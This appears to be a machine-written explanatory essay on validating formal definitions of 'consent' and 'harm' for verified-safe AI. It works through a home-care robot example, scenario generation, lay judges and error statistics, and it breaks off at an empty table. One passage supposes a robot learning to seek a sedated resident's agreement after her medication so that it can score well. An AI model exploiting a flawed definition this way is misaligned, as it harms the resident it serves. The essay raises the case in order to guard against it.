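# Testing formal definitions of "harm" and "consent" by asking non-experts about generated scenarios

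## What it means to ground a word like "consent" in a formal model

In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a system has a certain property. Engineers rely on it for flight controllers and microchips. Some AI researchers want to apply it to AI systems that act among people, where the properties worth proving contain ordinary words, such as "the system must not harm anyone" or "the system must not act without consent." A computer cannot evaluate an ordinary word, so somebody has to replace it with a formula over the variables of a mathematical model of the system's surroundings. Such a formula is a *grounding* of the word.

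If the grounding is wrong, the proof stays valid, but the system can still do what the proof was meant to rule out. One way to look for the mistake is to generate concrete situations, describe them in plain language, ask people without training in formal methods whether the word applies, and compare their answers with the formula's truth values. The method borrows from requirements engineering, the practice of finding out what a system should do, and from survey research on how people use moral and legal words.

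### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the framework in which the problem is hardest to avoid. Besides the AI itself, a "guaranteed safe" system has a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions change its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which describes which effects are acceptable; and a *verifier*, which produces checkable evidence that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

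An appendix gives a precise version of this. A *world state* assigns a value to every variable in the world model. Let S be the set of world states, A the set of the AI's possible actions, and O the set of its possible observations.

- A policy π maps each history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action.
- A world model m maps a state and an action to a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. It is a set because the designers may not know the odds.
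- A specification ψ maps a policy and a world model to a number between 0 and 1.
- A verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range.

An everyday word enters through ψ. For example, a robot might be required not to send video of a person without consent. The grounding of "consent" is a function G from states to true or false. Then ψ(π, m) could be the lowest probability, over everything m allows, that the robot never sends video in a state where G is false. The verifier uses only G, so the proof would be the same if G were named "blue" instead of "consent".

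*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from programming. The requirement is to sort a list, but the specification demands only that the output be in increasing order, so a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it. The paper's test set also contains 182 faulty pairings of an English requirement with a formal contract in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. All 182 pass verification because the underlying benchmark was designed that way, so the figure is not a failure rate, but it shows that a successful proof does not reveal this kind of fault.

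*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes formalization, which chooses the definitions, from verification, which establishes the result under the declared assumptions, and validation, which assesses whether the definitions capture what somebody intended. Safety engineers similarly separate the question of whether a system meets its specification from whether the specification meets the needs of users, developers or society. Validation does not end in a proof. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark in which language models repair real software and prove the repairs correct, treats the step from intent to specification as one that no guarantee covers. The reason, according to Lahiri (2026) in *Intent Formalization*, is that the user is the only oracle for a specification's correctness.

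Validating a specification is harder with a public than with a single user. People disagree about how an AI system should behave, so validation will not extract one correct specification from them. Voting or deliberation can settle the disagreement in a way that most people accept, but people are then deciding what the word means rather than discovering it.

### What the framework asks of broad words

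Many systems can do without broad words like "harm". An automated search for medicines, for example, can work under a limit on how dangerous a molecule may be. Dalrymple and colleagues write that general-purpose assistants may need specifications that invoke broad definitions of harm, which they acknowledge are hard to supply. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the world model would have to be very detailed. "Harm" is also vague, because in some cases it is controversial whether a person has been harmed. A measurable proxy may track harm well in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the proxy, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate to stay reliable, especially when the AI plans well.

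They offer partial remedies. One is a "conservative" predicate, which is sufficient but not necessary for safety. Another is a causal definition of harm, which they sketch in an appendix and call only a starting point. Under this definition, an event is harmful if it causes an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. They also briefly suggest that AI systems could generate cases where two candidate specifications differ, and the check described below builds on this idea.

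In this framework, collective deliberation ideally determines the risk criteria that a specification encodes. The paper says one benefit of a concrete specification is that outsiders can audit and dispute it. But most outsiders cannot read temporal logic, so they would probably have to dispute a definition of consent through specific cases.

Work since 2024 has made the definitions more urgent. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proves bounds on how far an AI's deployment can raise the odds of a harmful event, but leaves the designer to specify that event, so the theorems are only as good as the designer's choice. Proofs may also become easier to produce. Dalrymple directs the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the British Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA (2025) announced that the programme would broaden its mathematical toolkit instead of investing in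 specialised AI systems, because frontier models had advanced faster than expected. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes that toolkit as a way for fleets of AI agents to produce formally verified artifacts at great speed and scale. If this succeeds, sound definitions could become harder to obtain than proofs.

### A robot, a resident and two groundings

Household robots are among the applications that Dalrymple and colleagues list. Their sketch of the world model covers the layouts of homes, the tasks and the constraints on the robot, none of which is enough to define consent. Suppose that a home-care robot may send video of a resident, Mrs Hall, to a relative only with her consent. The designers add five yes-or-no variables: whether the robot asked her, whether she answered yes, whether she is an adult, whether she has withdrawn her answer, and whether she was capable of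 deciding at the time. Two candidate groundings are:

- **G1** = asked ∧ answered yes ∧ adult ∧ ¬withdrawn
- **G2** = G1 ∧ capable

Five such variables allow 32 world states. G1 is true in two of them and G2 in one, so they differ only in the state where Mrs Hall meets every condition of G1 but is not capable of deciding. A scenario built on that state is a *distinguishing scenario*. An *edge case* is a scenario in which a small change to the facts would change the grounding's result. If a small change means flipping one variable, ten of the 32 states are edge cases for G1. In the other 22, at least two conditions of G1 fail, and the designers would learn little from most of those.

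Careful reading might not expose the weakness of G1. Amster and colleagues test a paraphrase method in which one language model translates a formal statement into English without seeing the requirement, and a second compares the translation with the requirement. On average, the method correctly classifies 93% of their faithful and faulty Dafny contracts. But G1 has no fuller English requirement to compare with its translation, which would be that an adult was asked, said yes and has not taken it back. That sounds like a decent definition of consent, and its weakness becomes apparent only when somebody imagines a specific case like Mrs Hall's.

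### One pass through the check

The first step is to generate a world state, using methods that range from random sampling to solvers. One example is the state on which G1 and G2 differ.

The second step is to render the state as a *scenario*, a form that a non-expert can read or see. A scenario may also cover a short sequence of states. The scenario for this state could read: "Mrs Hall is 81. An hour ago a nurse gave her a strong sedative, and she cannot follow a conversation. The robot asks whether it may send video of her to her son. She murmurs yes." Survey researchers call a short written case like this a *vignette*, and usually vary one or more of its facts between respondents. This scenario adds details that the state does not contain, such as the nurse, the son and the murmur, and any of them might sway a reader.

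Next, a *lay judge*, a person without training in formal methods, answers whether Mrs Hall consented to the video. The answer is a *verdict* that the word applies, that it does not, or that the judge is unsure. Suppose the judge answers no.

G1 is true in this state but the verdict is "does not apply", so the scenario is a *counterexample* to G1 and exposes a possible fault in the formula. Formal-methods engineers also use "counterexample" for the output of a model checker, a program that searches a world model for a run in which the system breaks its specification. "Violating trace" is a better name for that output, which exposes a fault in the robot's behaviour, as measured by the formula.

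Last, the designers replace G1 with G2. The old proof no longer suffices, since a robot that sends video only when G1 holds may still send it while Mrs Hall is sedated. The designers have to prove the property again and may have to change the robot. G2 is also harder to comply with, because no sensor measures whether a person is capable of deciding. The robot must infer it from her speech or her medication record. The framework permits this because a specification may refer to facts that the AI does not observe directly. The loop then starts over with G2.

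### Three things a counterexample can reveal

In the sedation case, the rule was wrong. The world model already had a variable for capability, but G1 didn't use it. Adding one term fixed the formula.

Suppose that Mrs Hall is awake. The robot tells her that her son wants to see how she is, and she says yes, but he actually wants to use the footage to show her flat to a buyer. A judge who learns of this may well deny that she consented to the video. G1 and G2 are both true, and no other combination of the five variables can distinguish this request from an honest one, because both are the same world state. The purpose of the video is a *missing variable*, a fact that matters to the verdict but that the world model does not represent. A generator that only picks values for existing variables cannot target this case. It turns up when a writer has to invent a reason for the video, or when a judge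 asks what it was for.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) raises a related objection to the whole framework, that a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if the agent's class of world models is fundamentally wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues answer such objections in advance by asking for explicit uncertainty in the world model and for monitoring during use. They also require the world model to cover all effects relevant to the safety specification. That requirement does not help in the robot's case, because G1 makes the purpose of the video irrelevant to the specification, and a world model that omits the purpose therefore meets the requirement. Checking the model against the definition won't reveal the omission, so somebody outside both has to point it out.

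In a third scenario, Mrs Hall agreed in January to a daily video, when she was fully capable and fully informed. By June she has forgotten the agreement but never revoked it. Two people who know every fact of the case can still disagree about whether she consented to today's video, and neither has made an error that a new term or variable would correct. The designers, or whoever has the authority, must choose a reading. Because the framework allows a set of specifications instead of just one, the designers could take a cautious approach and let the robot send video only when every reading in the set permits it.

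This last possibility distinguishes the check from the most similar method in programming. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that finds inputs on which candidate programs behave differently and asks the user to mark each proposed result as "Yes", "No" or "Undef". In a small study with 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it. A TiCoder user is the authority on what she meant, but no single lay judge has that authority over what "consent" means.

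A single negative verdict could mean that the rule is wrong, the model lacks a relevant fact, people disagree about what the word means, or the judge misread the text. To tell these apart, the designers need several judges and their reasons. If the judges agree and cite a fact that the model contains, the rule is probably wrong. If they agree but cite a fact that the model lacks, the model is probably incomplete. If they understood the same facts and still disagree, the problem is probably the meaning of the word.

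### Which mistake is worse

A grounding can disagree with a lay judge's verdict in two ways. In a *false inclusion*, the formula is true but the judge says the word does not apply. In a *false exclusion*, the formula is false but the judge says the word applies. The sedated yes is a false inclusion for G1. An example of a false exclusion is Mrs Hall calling out "Show my daughter the roses!" G1 and G2 are both false because nobody asked her, yet many people would call this consent.

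Whether false inclusions or false exclusions are more dangerous depends on the word's role in the specification. "Consent" acts as a permission, since the robot may send video only where consent holds. Let G be the set of states in which the grounding is true, and C the set in which people would say that she consented. The verifier establishes that whenever the robot sends video, the state is in G. People want the state to be in C, which follows if G is contained in C, meaning there are no false inclusions. False exclusions don't affect this inference and only make the robot refuse to send video when it could have agreed.

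The directions swap for a prohibition. Let G now be the states that the grounding counts as harm, and H those that people would call harm. The proof establishes that the robot never brings about a state in G. To guarantee what people want, which is that it never brings about a state in H, H must be contained in G. Each false exclusion, a state in H but not in G, is a harm that the robot may cause while its certificate remains valid. So a *conservative* grounding, in the sense of Dalrymple and colleagues, is narrow for consent and wide for harm.

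A false inclusion can matter a great deal even if it rarely occurs in ordinary life. Few people ask a sedated woman for permission to film her, but a robot that scores well by sending videos could learn that Mrs Hall agrees more readily after her evening medication, and nothing in G1 counts against asking her then. This is Goodhart's law applied to a definition, and it is why one confirmed false inclusion can outweigh many cases of agreement.

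The safer error also has drawbacks. If every discomfort counts as harm, the robot cannot help Mrs Hall out of bed. Which error is safer also depends on how a particular specification uses the word. Suppose the designers add a rule that the robot must connect a video call to Mrs Hall's doctor when she has fallen and consents to the call. Consent now triggers an obligation, so if the model fails to count her consent, she is left on the floor without the call. With both rules in force, neither narrowing nor widening the single grounding of "consent" is safe for both.

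## How test scenarios are generated and put into words

The Mrs Hall example has five yes-or-no variables and so only 32 world states, which a designer could read in full, but a model with 40 such variables has about a trillion. A program therefore has to choose the few that lay judges will see, and how it chooses them determines which mistakes in the grounding the test can reveal.

### Any state that fits the formula

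The simplest tool is a satisfiability solver, a program that takes a formula over yes-or-no variables and either returns values that make it true or proves that none exist. For G1 it might return the ordinary case: the robot asked, Mrs Hall said yes, she is an adult, she has not withdrawn her answer, and she is capable of deciding. To get a second state, the designer adds a condition that excludes the first and runs the solver again. It returns the only other state that satisfies G1, which is the same except that she is not capable of deciding. A third run finds no more states, so the designer has now seen everything that G1 counts as consent, including a yes given under sedation.

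A realistic grounding has far too many satisfying states to go through them all, and a solver returns them in no useful order. *Alloy*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, presents Alloy as a language and toolkit for exploring the structures that arise in software designs. The analyser that comes with it has the same problem, since it generates arbitrary examples of whatever the engineer has written. If an example looks wrong, the description is too loose.

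Examples that satisfy the formula can only reveal false inclusions. To look for false exclusions, the designer negates the formula and asks the solver for a state in which G1 is false. Most of those states fail at least two conditions, so the solver might well return a scenario in which nobody asked a child and the child gave no answer. The verdict will then match G1, but the scenario will not have tested much.

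Some of the 32 states are also impossible. In several, Mrs Hall answered yes although nobody asked her. If a yes presupposes a question and a withdrawal presupposes a yes, only 16 states are possible. The designers can add these two constraints to the world model so that judges don't spend time on impossible scenarios. But each constraint is an assumption about the world, and one that is too strict will exclude real cases.

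### Edge cases and near misses

In 1970 Patrick Winston wrote a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from examples. He found it useful to show the program *near misses*, structures that failed to be an arch for only one reason, such as having uprights that touched. The single difference allowed the program to identify which feature mattered.

The same idea works for a grounding. The designer asks for a state s where G1 is true and a state t, the near miss, where G1 is false, with the distance d(s, t) as small as possible. For yes-or-no variables, d is the number of variables whose values differ between s and t.

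Montaghami and Rayside built a prototype called Bordeaux that runs this search for Alloy. They illustrate it with a model of degree requirements in which a student needs two courses to graduate. The examples that fit the model all look fine. Bordeaux then adds one course to one of these examples and shows the result as a case the model forbids. The engineer sees at once that the rule requires *exactly* two courses and bars anyone who took a third from graduating. Another near miss only rearranges the prerequisites, which doesn't help the engineer, so Bordeaux lets the user restrict which parts of an example may change.

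In the five models that Montaghami and Rayside tried, adding or removing one item was always enough to cross the boundary. This let them narrow the search and split it into parallel parts, which cut the average time from several minutes to 2.2 seconds. Their experiments show that near misses can be found quickly for small models. But they measured computing time and distance and involved no users, so they don't show that people find more mistakes with near misses.

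For G1, the search could start from the ordinary case, in which all conditions hold and Mrs Hall is capable. Three near misses are one change away: she does not say yes, she is a minor, or she has taken her answer back. The constraint that a yes presupposes a question rules out a fourth single change, to "the robot did not ask". The nearest possible state without a question also has no answer, so it is two changes away. This is the state when Mrs Hall calls out "Show my daughter the roses!", so a search that stops at one change would miss this false exclusion.

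A more serious limitation is that near misses test the conditions a formula contains but don't reveal the ones it ignores. Flipping "capable" leaves G1 true, so the search never presents that flip as a boundary. A sedated person's yes may still appear as the satisfying half of some pair, but only by chance. A designer can partly compensate by asking the search for two states that differ in one variable and get the *same* answer from G1. If judges give different verdicts on the two, the formula has left out a variable that matters.

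### States on which two candidates disagree

When the designers have two candidate groundings, they can ask the solver directly for a state on which they differ. For the two definitions of consent, the query simplifies as follows:

- G1 ∧ ¬G2
- = G1 ∧ ¬(G1 ∧ capable)
- = G1 ∧ ¬capable
- = asked ∧ answered yes ∧ adult ∧ ¬withdrawn ∧ ¬capable

The last line fixes all five variables, so the solver returns only the scenario in which a sedated person says yes. The reverse query, G2 ∧ ¬G1, has no solution because G2 includes every condition of G1.

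*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) builds its tool, PICK, on this query. If no scenario satisfies one candidate but not the other, the two are equivalent and PICK groups them together. With more than two candidates, PICK looks for scenarios that divide them, so that one answer counts for or against several formulas. The method needs a formal language in which a program can negate formulas, combine them, and draw examples from the result. Prasad and colleagues add that the scenarios must be small and self-contained enough for a person to judge.

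PICK can take rival formulas from several language models, from repeated runs of one model, or from small alterations to one formula, ideally modelled on mistakes that people are known to make. Montaghami (2017), in *Debugging Relational Declarative Models with Discriminating Examples*, generates hypotheses about what might be wrong with a declarative model and then searches for examples that discriminate between them. His case study is a model of the "dining philosophers", a small, well-known textbook problem about processes that compete for shared resources. Alloy experts wrote the model, but it still shipped with the analyser for several years with a bug in it.

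Once the designers have good rival definitions, a distinguishing scenario is probably the best use of a judge's time, because it takes little effort and settles a definite question. It can't help when all the rival definitions share a fault, as G1 and G2 do in ignoring the purpose of the video.

### Awkward cases from a language model

A language model can generate scenarios with details outside the five variables. The designers can give it the English requirement and the formula, and ask for situations in which G1 is true but a reader might hesitate. It might generate one in which Mrs Hall says yes because she thinks the robot will otherwise withhold her dinner, or one in which a friend who was never asked is sitting behind her in a dressing gown.

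A case like this does not come with a world state, so somebody has to read it and fill in the variables. In the dinner case, Mrs Hall is a capable adult who was asked, said yes and has not withdrawn. G1 and G2 are both true. A judge who denies that she consented has identified pressure as a missing variable.

*Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of such a generator. The system it describes lets members of a community on Discord, a chat platform, write instructions for a shared bot in plain English. Each instruction has a trigger, such as "angry or aggressive language", and an action. The instructions correspond to the grounding, and the bot's reply corresponds to the formula's answer.

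Botender checks for ambiguous wording, overly narrow wording, and side effects on the community. For each kind of problem, it prompts a language model to pick out a suspicious phrase, then uses a second prompt to generate a chat message that should expose the problem. The bot replies to the message, and a third prompt is used to check whether the reply shows the problem. A final prompt is used to select five cases. After every change to an instruction, Botender reruns the cases that members have saved, so that a new fix does not undo an earlier one unnoticed.

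Kuo and colleagues compared these cases with standard test cases in a survey of 90 people with experience of online communities. Each person saw one of nine instructions with five cases of each type. Botender's cases scored 4.1 against 3.5 for revealing room for improvement, and 3.9 against 3.2 for being likely to divide opinion. The second score measures how much participants expected others to disagree, not actual disagreement. Most participants also preferred Botender's set overall, without knowing which set was which.

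Next, 31 members of six Discord communities used the system for five days. They saved 800 cases, 95% of which came from the generator. That share probably overstates how much members valued the generator, because voting on a generated case saved it, and members had to vote on at least one case before they could save an edit. Members said that 59% of their edits responded to specific cases and 37% to general issues. The field study had no comparison group, so it does not show that the communities ended up with better rules than they would have written without the system.

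Some members wanted cases in which two of the bot's tasks conflict, but Botender does not generate these. The method in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) might produce them. It repeatedly draws two policies from a collection and has GPT-5 write challenging cases inspired by the pair. For Mrs Hall's robot, one could pair the rule on video with the rule on calling her doctor.

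A solver can also screen what a language model writes. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model wrote moral dilemmas along with logical encodings of the duties involved, and the solver Z3 checked the encodings. Of these, 77.7% passed. Another 15.4% did not encode dilemmas, because a person could satisfy all the duties at once. This check takes little compute and catches a failure that is easy to miss in fluent prose, but it examines only the encoding, so it cannot detect when the encoding misrepresents the story.

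### Putting a state into words

A solver returns values, which a person must be able to read before giving a verdict. The state on which G1 and G2 disagree could go to the judges as a table:

| Fact | Value |
|---|---|
| The robot asked Mrs Hall | yes |
| She answered yes | yes |
| She is an adult | yes |
| She has withdrawn her answer | no |
| She was capable of deciding | no |

The non-experts could also read the scenario as prose: "Mrs Hall has dementia and does not know what year it is, but her face lights up when anyone mentions her son. The robot asks whether it may send him a video of her. 'Oh yes,' she says, 'and tell him to bring the dog.'"

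Both renderings describe the same state, yet they could easily get different verdicts. The last row of the table makes the answer almost obvious. In the prose, readers have to work out whether Mrs Hall can decide about a video, and some will think that she can. A reader who answers "she consented" may believe that consent does not require capability, or may believe that she was capable. The first belief counts against G2, while the second means that the text failed to convey the state. To distinguish them, the designers can also ask, "Was Mrs Hall able to decide about this?"

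*Discerning What Matters* (2025) examines, among other questions, whether assessments of moral competence change when a vignette identifies the morally relevant features in advance. A table is useful for checking a grounding because it isolates the rule, and prose is useful because it is closer to what the robot and the people around it will face.

The dementia vignette and the earlier one about the sedative fit the same five values but differ in their added details, so a designer who tested only one of them might draw the wrong conclusion about the whole class of cases. Having several writers each describe the same state would show how much the verdict depends on those details. To limit this problem, the prompt used to generate moral dilemmas in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) requires a neutral tone and generic names and places. This removes some accidental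 cues, but also context that people use when they judge real situations.

Readers fill in missing details, so leaving one out isn't neutral. If the text doesn't say why the son wants the video, most readers will assume an innocent reason. Pictures and animations, by contrast, can't leave much open. An animation of Mrs Hall has to give her a face, a posture and a tone of voice, any of which could suggest how alert she is. But an animation shows the order of events without relying on grammar, which helps when the scenario is a sequence of states.

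### How people responded to machine-written vignettes

Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, tested whether vignettes built from a formal template have the effects that the template predicts. Their template has three yes-or-no variables:

- whether a harm is a means to a good end or a side effect
- whether the harm would have happened anyway
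- whether the person acts or fails to prevent someone else from acting

GPT-4 filled in the people, actions and harms, and a program combined them into text. In one story, an architect can renovate a park, which will close it to the public for a while. Each of the 50 scenarios has eight combinations, for a total of 400 items.

In a first experiment, 80 people rated how good or bad the events were in ten of the scenarios. GPT-4 was told to write mild and severe versions. On a seven-point scale, people rated severe harms 1.42 points worse than mild ones, and very good outcomes 0.69 points better than mildly good ones. So the model could control at least one feature well enough for readers to notice.

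In a second experiment, 100 people judged whether the action was permissible and whether the person intended the harm. As predicted, people were less accepting when the harm was avoidable and when it was a means to an end, but the estimated differences in permissibility were only 0.24 and 0.09. Contrary to the prediction and to earlier research, they did not judge harmful actions more severely than harmful omissions.

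Fränken and colleagues offer two explanations. First, an omission in their stories meant not stopping another person, which is different from not interfering with a runaway trolley. Readers may also have assumed facts that the text left out, for example that somebody else would renovate the park if this architect did not. The harm would then seem unavoidable even in the version meant to make it avoidable.

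When designers testing a grounding change "capable" from yes to no, the verdicts may hardly move because the text didn't make readers believe that capability had changed. The designers might then wrongly conclude that capability is irrelevant to consent. When they get a null result, they therefore need to check separately that readers took in the altered fact.

GPT-4 also could not reliably distinguish means from side effects when it wrote both versions together, so the researchers had to generate them separately and supervise that stage. Newer models may well manage the distinction, but a designer should test this for each variable before relying on it.

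More recent checks mostly suggest that machine-written scenarios are plausible. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) generates safety tests for AI agents. Two annotators independently rated 160 of its 960 machine-expanded scenarios for realism, correct labels and suitable tools, and their pass-or-fail decisions agreed on 147 (91.9%). They noted problems in 13 scenarios, most often unclear roles or tasks and labels that did not match the story. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reports average realism ratings between 2.88 and 2.97 out of 3 for 144 scenarios, but the raters were three language models. The researchers' own reading agreed, though this is much weaker evidence than ratings from independent people.

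Maximising realism may also be a mistake. A strict realism filter could remove atypical scenes, such as one where a sedated woman murmurs yes to a robot. It would be better to ask reviewers whether the situation *could* happen, particularly with a robot that gains something from making it happen.

Evidence on diversity and bias is mixed. *Consistency Is Not Validity* found that its synthetic dilemmas covered a similar range of meanings to dilemmas from the literature. The literature set scored slightly higher on one measure with all three text-analysis models, but the confidence intervals overlapped. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites studies which found that machine-written text has a less varied vocabulary and a more positive tone, and tends to suppress underrepresented perspectives. Even light editing by a model can change what a text means. Both sets of findings can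 be true, because vignettes can cover many topics and still be written from one point of view. A positive tone would be a particular problem for consent, because affectionate sons and polite robots make a yes look more genuine.

### Translation errors between prose and logic

Researchers have measured translation from prose into logic much more closely than translation from logic into prose. Most of this work uses linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen always, eventually, or until something else happens. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, and only 49 of the formulas had the right meaning. In one case the model translated "unless" as a simple negation, when it meant "until a condition occurs".

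The same mistake could happen with a rule like "The robot may film in the kitchen unless Mrs Hall objects." Reading "unless" as a negation lets the robot film whenever she is not objecting, while reading it as "until" lets the robot film only up to her first objection. If she objects on Monday and says nothing on Tuesday, only the first reading lets the robot film on Tuesday. Most people could say whether it should be allowed to film that day, though few would spot the difference in a formula.

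Automatic checks of form do not catch such errors. The system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced well-formed formulas 93.7% of the time, but only 27.8% of its outputs were equivalent to the intended meaning. That was the best result in its comparison, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given five examples, reached 15.4%. Newer general models are probably much better than the ones in these studies, so the error rates are out of date. But a well-formed formula can still have the wrong meaning, which is a reason to test every translation on examples. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) supplies sequences of events for this purpose along with its formulas, and its benchmark revealed significant weaknesses in translation systems that had seemed dependable. Its sentences come from only 43 templates, so ordinary requirements may be even harder to translate.

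*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) considers how untrained people could check the result. It has the model explain which part of each formula corresponds to which part of the requirement, and it discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines. The timeline is safer because a program derives it from the formula, whereas a model that misinterprets "unless" may well repeat the mistake in its explanation.

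Putting a single state into words is probably easier than any of this, since the input is just a list of values. The designers can test the text by asking someone who hasn't seen the state to read it and fill in the variables. If the values don't match, the text needs rewriting before any judge sees it. Amster and colleagues used the same idea in their paraphrase check on Dafny contracts, but they tested the formula rather than the scenario. A language model could run this check at scale, with people checking a sample.

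### When one model writes both the definition and its tests

If a language model drafts the grounding of "consent" and leaves out the purpose of the video, the same model may well leave it out of the test scenarios too. All the tests then pass, and the designers become more confident in the grounding without having learned anything new about it.

There is good evidence of this pattern in programming. Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had language models write programs and then tests for them. Faults in the code reappeared in the tests as expected behaviour, so the code and tests agreed but were both wrong. Tests written after faulty code had a fault-detection rate of 14%, significantly lower than independently generated tests. The obvious remedy is to write scenarios from the English requirement, in a new session that does not include the formula. This takes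 little effort and is worth doing, but it removes only the influence of the draft and leaves the model's own habits in place.

Shi and Luo (2026) also measured those habits in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, which analysed 14,320 tests written by four language models under four prompting strategies. The tests concentrated on normal inputs and expected outcomes and left unusual values unchecked. The models did well on boundaries they could infer directly and badly on the others. By analogy, a model given G1 will easily produce a scenario about a resident just under 18, because the formula mentions adulthood, but nothing in G1 suggests a son with a hidden motive. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that model-written tests missed bugs in human code much more often than bugs in model-written code. If that carries over, a language model would test a definition drafted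 by lawyers less well than one drafted by another model.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* used a mixture of o4-mini, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet to write its 600 dilemmas, to avoid bias. Mixing models may not remove bias, though, because models from different companies make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap, especially among more accurate models and models from the same developer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model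 at 90.5%.

These results are discouraging for voting, but less so for generating scenarios. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Some of those answers must have been lucky guesses, and voting can't identify which model is right. Generating scenarios doesn't require a vote, though. If only one of the 15 models produces a scenario with the hidden motive, the designers can still show it to lay judges, who will decide whether the motive matters. So it makes sense to pool scenarios from several models and keep the unusual ones rather than those most models would have written. How much pooling helps is still uncertain, because the studies measured answers to questions, not invented scenarios.

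Pooling judgments works only if the judges are people. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* uses simulated raters. In early trials, a model that simply adopted an identity and answered yes or no gave too narrow a range of opinions. The final version generates identities in opposed pairs, has each one reflect on the topic before answering, and asks the question in both positive and negative form. This may produce more variety, but the opinions still come from language models, which could miss the same problems as the model that wrote the definition. Prasad and colleagues object to using generative AI to check generative AI for a similar reason, since it doesn't help when the specification is wrong or the misconception is systematic.

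A solver doesn't favour normal inputs as a language model does, so it will generate a case where someone says yes while sedated as readily as an ordinary yes. But it can only use the variables the designers list. To go beyond that list without a language model, the designers need people to suggest cases. PICK lets users edit a scenario or add a new one, and Prasad and colleagues observe that a machine-generated example sometimes inspires a more interesting variant. Some people will be better at this than others. Shi and Luo note that human-written tests also favour normal inputs, so the designers' colleagues may think of the same cases as the designers. A nurse who has seen relatives press a patient for a signature is more likely to think of a new one, for example by asking why the son wants the video.

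## What a set of judged scenarios can and cannot prove

Suppose lay judges read 300 scenarios and agree with the formal definition on every one. What their agreement proves depends on how the designers chose the scenarios and what they assume about the word's meaning. In a model with ten yes-or-no variables, five scenarios can be enough to prove the definition correct under a strong assumption, but without any assumption the judges would have to read all 1,024.

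### Random scenarios and the rule of three

Say the designers draw scenarios at random from the situations the robot will meet, and the grounding is wrong in a share p of those situations. One scenario misses the error with probability 1 − p, and n independent scenarios all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest error that a clean run leaves plausible, the designers set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

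- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

If 300 verdicts reveal no errors in the grounding, we can be 95% confident that it is wrong in less than about 1% of situations. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 such verdicts. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons whose records show no complications, for samples of more than 30 patients.

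A bound of 1% does not rule out a rare flaw. If a resident says yes under sedation in one situation out of 10,000, the chance that 300 random scenarios include such a case is about 3% (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰). The designers would need about 30,000 scenarios for a 95% chance of seeing one. The bound also holds only for the mix of situations they sampled. If a robot learns to ask Mrs Hall after her evening medication, that mix changes, and a case that used to be one in 10,000 might become one in ten.

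The 1% figure also covers both kinds of mistake, although only false inclusions make the video rule unsafe. If G1, the four-condition definition of consent, is true in one situation out of 20, only about 15 of the 300 scenarios could have revealed a false inclusion. Even if none of those 15 did, the error rate among the cases that G1 treats as consent could still be as high as 18%. The designers would do better to draw all 300 scenarios from situations where G1 is true.

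Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object to relying on such bounds because the bounds ignore what people already know. Suppose past experience leads the designers to think a new definition has a 50% chance of having a flaw that covers one situation in 10,000, and a 50% chance of having no flaw. By Bayes's rule, 300 clean verdicts lower the chance of a flaw only slightly, to (0.5 × 0.97) / (0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5), or about 49%.

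### Confirming a definition with five scenarios

Choosing the scenarios deliberately can greatly reduce the number needed. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) studies how few labelled examples a teacher needs to single out one rule from a known class. A *teaching set* is a set of labelled examples that only one rule in the class fits. To check a grounding, the designers treat all the meanings the word might have as the class, and see whether the judges' answers to the scenarios in a teaching set match the grounding's predictions.

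Suppose the model now has ten facts about Mrs Hall, all worded positively. Four come from G1: the robot asked her, she said yes, she is an adult, and her answer still stands. The other six are that she is capable of deciding, knows what the video is for, knows who will see it, is under no pressure, has agreed in writing, and has someone she trusts with her. The designers assume that consent requires some of these ten facts, all of them together, and nothing else. That leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible meanings, and five scenarios are enough to confirm G1 as the right one:

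| Scenario | Verdict if G1 is right |
|---|---|
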